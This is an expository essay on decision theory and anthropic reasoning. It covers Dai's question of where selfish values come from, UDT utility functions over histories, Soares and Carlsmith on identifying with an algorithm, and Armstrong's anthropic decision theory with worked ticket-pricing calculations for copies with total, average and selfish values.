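Two years after proposing UDT, Dai asked in *Where do selfish values come from?* (Dai, 2011) how anyone could build an agent that cares about itself more than about others, and described some possible designs.

An agent's utility could depend on what it perceives, as in AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner that maximizes the reward it receives. Or the agent's designer could give it a fixed utility function about the world that contains a detailed description of the agent, so that it cares about whatever fits the description. Or the agent could start out caring about everyone, and with each observation stop caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

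The middle column of the following table is Dai's verdict on each design, and the last applies the same designs to the two rooms.

| What the agent's utility depends on | When Omega asks for \$100 | On seeing "room 1" |
|---|---|---|
| Its own perceptions | refuses | keeps the money |
| A fixed description of the agent | pays | depends on whether the description fits one woman or both |
| Everyone who has made the same observations | refuses | keeps the money |

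The designs that refuse Omega are flawed by their own standards. Before the women see their numbers, an agent who cares about her own perceptions would pay almost \$4,950 for a device that forces the woman in room 1 to hand over the \$100. The same agent would want to smash the device if she then saw "1". The ice-cream case has the same structure. In the comments on the 2011 post, Dai uses a version of it to argue that an egoist who is about to be copied would want to turn herself into another kind of agent.

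Dai says that such agents aren't reflectively consistent, meaning that they would replace themselves if they could. As soon as it could rewrite itself, an AI that narrowed its concern with every observation would make whatever it cared about at that moment its fixed utility function. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study more generally when agents keep their properties over time, using several versions of UDT.

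Human beings are more puzzling, because we seem to care about ourselves more than about others, yet nobody is born with a detailed description of herself in her brain. One commenter replies that a brain doesn't need a description because it can point to itself, much as a number can mark a position in a file on a computer. The number would pick out different data on another computer, but it works as long as it stays where it is. This is a good account of how a creature that knows very little about itself can still be selfish. It doesn't help with copying, because if we duplicate the whole computer, the same number picks out two sets of data.

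Another commenter sees no mystery, because you are connected only to your own nervous system and feel only your own pleasures and pains. Dai replies that this is the perception-based design and has that design's problems.

An AI would freeze its values where they were, but Dai thinks a person has other options. The person might decide that it was a mistake to let observations change what she cares about, and rewind her values to an earlier state. If she rewound them to before her first observation, she would no longer be selfish. Or she might keep her values and accept that her decision theory is irrational. Dai concluded only that selfishness may raise as many difficult philosophical questions as altruism. In a 2024 comment on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, Dai still didn't know whether it is correct to have indexical values.

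The argument that selfish agents would change themselves has limits. As with the pill, the change is worth making only before the copying. Even then, a selfish woman might decline it because she values being selfish for its own sake, or because she expects her copies to bargain with each other despite their different wants.

Dai's argument adds a point about the main question that neither side of the 2023 exchange had quite made. Adopting UDT doesn't make a selfish woman care about her copies. But if her selfishness is indexical, UDT can't use it until she replaces "me" with something else, and what she chooses may well include her copies. She might then start helping them after she switches from CDT to UDT, but her new utility function would be the reason. UDT would have worked equally well with one that left them out.

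### What UDT's utility function can contain

Dai later said that UDT "solves" the problem of indexical values only by assuming that agents don't have any. The assumption is in the form of the utility function, which takes whole histories of the world as inputs. Such a history doesn't specify which of the people in it is me.

Such a function doesn't have to treat copies alike, as Dai pointed out in the 2023 exchange. Suppose a dollar for the woman in room 2 counts as much as $k$ dollars for the woman in room 1. A UDT agent with this utility function pays when $10{,}000k > 100$, or $k > 0.01$. If $k$ is 0.005, she keeps her \$100, and she would have endorsed that policy before she saw her number. So the payment that makes UDT look generous depends on the agent's utility function.

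The woman in room 2 runs the same algorithm with the same utility function, so she favours room 1 too. She would give up \$100 of her own to get the other woman a single dollar, so this preference isn't selfishness. For each of them to favour herself, they would need different utility functions, but their brains were identical when they woke up.

UDT also makes it harder to separate an agent's beliefs from her values. Dai illustrates this with three boxes. One contains an apple, another an orange, and both are free. The third costs a penny and contains either an apple or an orange, depending on a coin toss. An agent who maximizes expected utility in the usual way never chooses the third box, because its value is an average of the other two minus a penny, which is always less than the value of the better free box. A UDT agent can choose it. Her utility function can apply to a pair of histories,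 one for each side of the coin, and she may prefer getting an apple in one and an orange in the other to getting the same fruit in both. No probability of heads fits that choice, so we can't say how likely she thinks heads is.

Most utility functions are less exotic. According to *Towards a New Decision Theory*, if what the agent wants in one history doesn't depend on what happens in another, we can represent her with an ordinary probability for each history and an ordinary utility function. But even then, her choices don't show whether the two halves in the mugging calculation are probabilities or amounts of caring. A critic can correctly describe the arithmetic by saying that she cares half as much about the heads history as she would if it were the only one. It is equally correct to say that she cares only about the actual world and, within it, only about doing whatever maximizes a certain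 fixed function.

This complicates the separation thesis, which assumes that utilities and probabilities are distinct. The thesis still holds for FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares wrote it, since their equation keeps $P$ separate from $V$. For UDT in its general form, we can say only that someone has to supply the weights, whatever we call them. The rule for choosing an output stays the same even if all the weight is on one history.

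### "You" as an algorithm

One can also refuse to ask which copy is "me". *Another attempt to explain UDT* recommends acting as though there were no fact about which copy you are until you find out. Until then, it says, "You're all your copies at once."

Soares defended a related view in an exchange with Carlsmith about the whiteboards. Carlsmith had found it almost magical that he could decide what appeared on a board light-years away. Soares thinks the sense of magic comes from using "you" for only one of the two bodies. On his view, if two bodies have seen, and are about to see, exactly the same things, no extra fact makes one of them you and the other a copy. You are in both places, so it is unsurprising that both hands move. You become two people when the bodies start to see different things.

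Soares also distinguishes a whole person from the much smaller part of her that makes a given decision. Two people would have to match in almost every detail to draw the same picture on a whiteboard, but they only have to do the same short calculation to make the same choice in a simple game. If both recognize a stag hunt, they may both hunt the stag because they reason alike. Soares wouldn't say that either controls the other, since the calculation determines both choices. Carlsmith replied that he identifies with his whole self, so he would still feel that he was controlling something far away. He thought the rest of the disagreement might be about which way of talking is best.

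If Soares is right, it is easier to see how one twin's decision can settle what both do. But we still need to know whose money to count. In the two-room case, "my money" would cover both women until they saw their numbers. After that they are different people, even on Soares's account, so the woman in room 1 could take "my money" to mean hers alone. Her concern would then narrow with each observation, and she would keep the \$100.

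She might instead keep identifying with the decision algorithm, which the woman in room 2 also runs. An algorithm has no bank account, so money for the algorithm can only mean money for the people who run it, and she still has to choose how to combine their balances. If she adds or averages them, she pays.

Anyone who thought of herself in this way really would care about her twin. When only she had a button, she would press it, because her twin's million would count as hers. This may be what some people have in mind when they say that FDT agents value their copies. But it is a view about personal identity, and a CDT agent could hold it too. She would then press the button because doing so causes her twin to receive money that she counts as her own. Soares doesn't seem to hold the view in this form. He describes himself as a whole person wrapped around the algorithm, and he is careful not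 to take credit for everything the algorithm brings about.

### The same rule with different values

Armstrong's paper is about *anthropic* problems, in which people have to reason from the fact that they exist. In one of them, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a machine called the incubator tosses a fair coin. It creates one person if the coin comes up heads, or two identical people in separate, identical rooms if it comes up tails. No one it creates can tell whether there is a second person. Each is offered a ticket that pays \$1 if the coin came up tails. What is the most she should pay for it?

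It is natural to start with the probability of tails, but philosophers disagree about what that is. They usually discuss it in terms of Sleeping Beauty, who wakes up once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with her memory of the first awakening erased. *Halfers* say that on waking she should still give tails a probability of 1/2, since she always knew she would wake up. *Thirders* say 2/3, because two of the three possible awakenings follow tails. (Their name comes from the 1/3 they give to heads.)

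Even if we knew who was right, we couldn't say what she should pay. On tails, both copies face the same offer and respond to it in the same way. A CDT agent ignores this, because her purchase doesn't cause the other one. An EDT agent who wants the copies to have as much money as possible between them counts both purchases. The highest price each would pay is as follows:

| | Halfer | Thirder |
|---|---|---|
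| CDT, counts one purchase | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| EDT, counts both purchases on tails | 2/3 | 4/5 |

A thirder who follows CDT and a halfer who follows EDT behave identically here, and Armstrong says this is generally so. We therefore can't infer a person's probabilities or decision theory from her bets alone. The price of 4/5 seems to come from counting the second copy twice, once in the probability of tails and again in the number of purchases. Combining both interpretations of Hamilton's relatedness would be a similar mistake.

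Armstrong avoids the argument about probabilities by using only the coin's ordinary chance of 1/2 and the link between the copies' decisions. Armstrong calls the resulting theory, anthropic decision theory (ADT), the anthropic version of UDT and FDT. We can keep ADT fixed and change only what the copies want.

Suppose they want their total money to be as large as possible. If the ticket costs $x$ dollars, a policy of buying is worth

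$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 2(1-x) = 1 - 1.5x,$$

so they should buy at any price below 2/3. If they want their average money to be as large as possible, the two purchases on tails count only once:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-x) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-x) = \tfrac{1}{2} - x.$$

Copies who value their average payoff should buy only below 50 cents. At 60 cents, they expect to lose ten cents by buying, while copies who value their total payoff expect to gain ten. All of them follow ADT, know the same facts about the coin, and are equally sure that any other copies will choose as they do. They differ in how they care about each other, and ADT gives no reason to prefer either way.

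The size of the group that they care about matters too. Suppose the copies value the average over themselves and $n$ other people, whose money the ticket doesn't affect. The highest price they should pay is then

$$\frac{2(1+n)}{4+3n},$$

which is 1/2 if there is nobody else, about 0.57 with one other person, and about 0.65 with ten. In a large population it approaches 2/3, so someone who cares about the average in a crowded world bets almost exactly like someone who cares about the total.

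Buying at 60 cents wouldn't show that a copy cared about the other copy. Armstrong also considers agents devoted to a single cause, such as making paperclips, who care about nobody's welfare, including their own. On tails, two of them buy tickets and both spend their winnings on paperclips. This doubles their profits, just as it doubles the total, so they also buy at prices below 2/3.

For copies who aren't exactly alike, Armstrong adds the idea of a *self-confirming linking*. A linking is a restriction on what two agents can jointly decide, such as "we will both choose the same thing". It is self-confirming if agents who both believe it make decisions that make it true. Twins in a prisoner's dilemma who believe they will choose alike both cooperate, so their belief is correct. If they believed they would choose differently, each would expect the other to do the opposite of whatever she did,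 so both would defect and the belief would be false. An ADT agent accepts a self-confirming linking with anyone who will do the same, and then maximizes expected utility on that assumption.

This allows for small differences in what the agents want. If each copy has an even chance of valuing the ticket at five cents more than it pays, perhaps because she likes its colour, the copies can still rely on each other to choose alike at any price below 2/3 or more than five cents above 2/3. ADT therefore has a clear answer in this example, whereas FDT had none for twins who differed slightly. Armstrong says ADT is incomplete, however, for agents who would disagree about how to divide the gains from cooperating, because they need an agreed way to divide them.

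### What a selfish copy should pay

Selfish copies have caused the most disagreement. The 2011 version of Armstrong's paper put their limit at 1/2. On tails each selfish copy ends up with $1-x$, and on heads the only copy loses $x$. In both cases this is also the average across copies. Since selfish copies and copies who value the average seemed to face the same payoffs, Armstrong concluded that they should make the same choice.

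*Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, a forum post by a user called Beluga, argues for 2/3. Beluga imagines that there are two cells, each with a gnome who was there before the coin toss. If a human appears in a gnome's cell, the gnome adopts her goals and advises her. Before the toss, a gnome has one chance in four of seeing nobody, one in four of seeing a human after heads, and two in four of seeing a human after tails. The advice to buy is therefore worth

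$$\tfrac{1}{4}\times 0 + \tfrac{1}{4}(-x) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-x) = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{3}{4}x,$$

which is positive below 2/3. The gnome's problem involves no puzzle about its own existence, and Beluga sees no reason for a selfish human to ignore its advice.

The gnome in the empty cell causes the difference. If heads produced only one cell with one gnome in it, every gnome would see a human, and the limit would fall to 1/2. So we have to decide whether a selfish person should count a possible world in which somebody just like her exists but she doesn't. A gnome in an empty cell gives that world a value of zero, while someone who values the average counts the other person's loss in full.

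Armstrong's 2017 revision accepts that both answers can be right, for different kinds of selfishness. Call the two possible copies Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. On heads, only one of them exists, and each is equally likely to be the one. A *physically selfish* Beauty cares only about Beauty, so a world that contains only Snow White is worth nothing to her either way. A *psychologically selfish* Beauty also ignores Snow White when both exist. But if Snow White alone exists, she counts Snow White's money as her own, because that is a person with her mind. If both women buy at price $x$, Beauty's utilities are:

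| Possible world | Probability | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Beauty exists | 1/4 | –*x* | –*x* |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | 0 | –*x* |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 – *x* | 1 – *x* |
| Highest price | | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The physically selfish column gives the gnome's calculation, and the psychologically selfish column gives the calculation for the average. At 60 cents, one selfish Beauty buys the ticket and the other refuses, though both follow ADT and neither would give up a cent for a copy alongside her.

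A commenter on Beluga's post found that the same ambiguity affects unselfish people. Someone who values the total money of everybody who exists should buy at prices below 2/3. If she values that total only in worlds where she herself exists, the policy of buying is worth $1 - 1.25x$, so she should buy at prices below 4/5. The 4/5 price, which looked like double counting, is correct for an agent with this slightly odd, indexical benevolence.

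A causal decision theorist can still reject the selfish results, because they rely on Armstrong's principle that situations with the same possible linked decisions and the same utilities call for the same choice. Armstrong acknowledges that this may seem to implicitly assume EDT, but replies that any selfish agent would want every other agent, including her own future copies, to follow the principle. That may be so, but wanting others to follow a rule doesn't commit her to following it herself, just as a selfish CDT agent in the twin game would like her twin to cooperate but defects herself.

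Armstrong thinks the confusion shows that selfishness isn't a stable concept, and that agents who could change their definition of it would have a reason to change it. He would start from what an agent wants and let that determine which of the copies she can usefully call "me", whereas philosophers often try to settle what makes someone the same person before working out what a selfish person should want.
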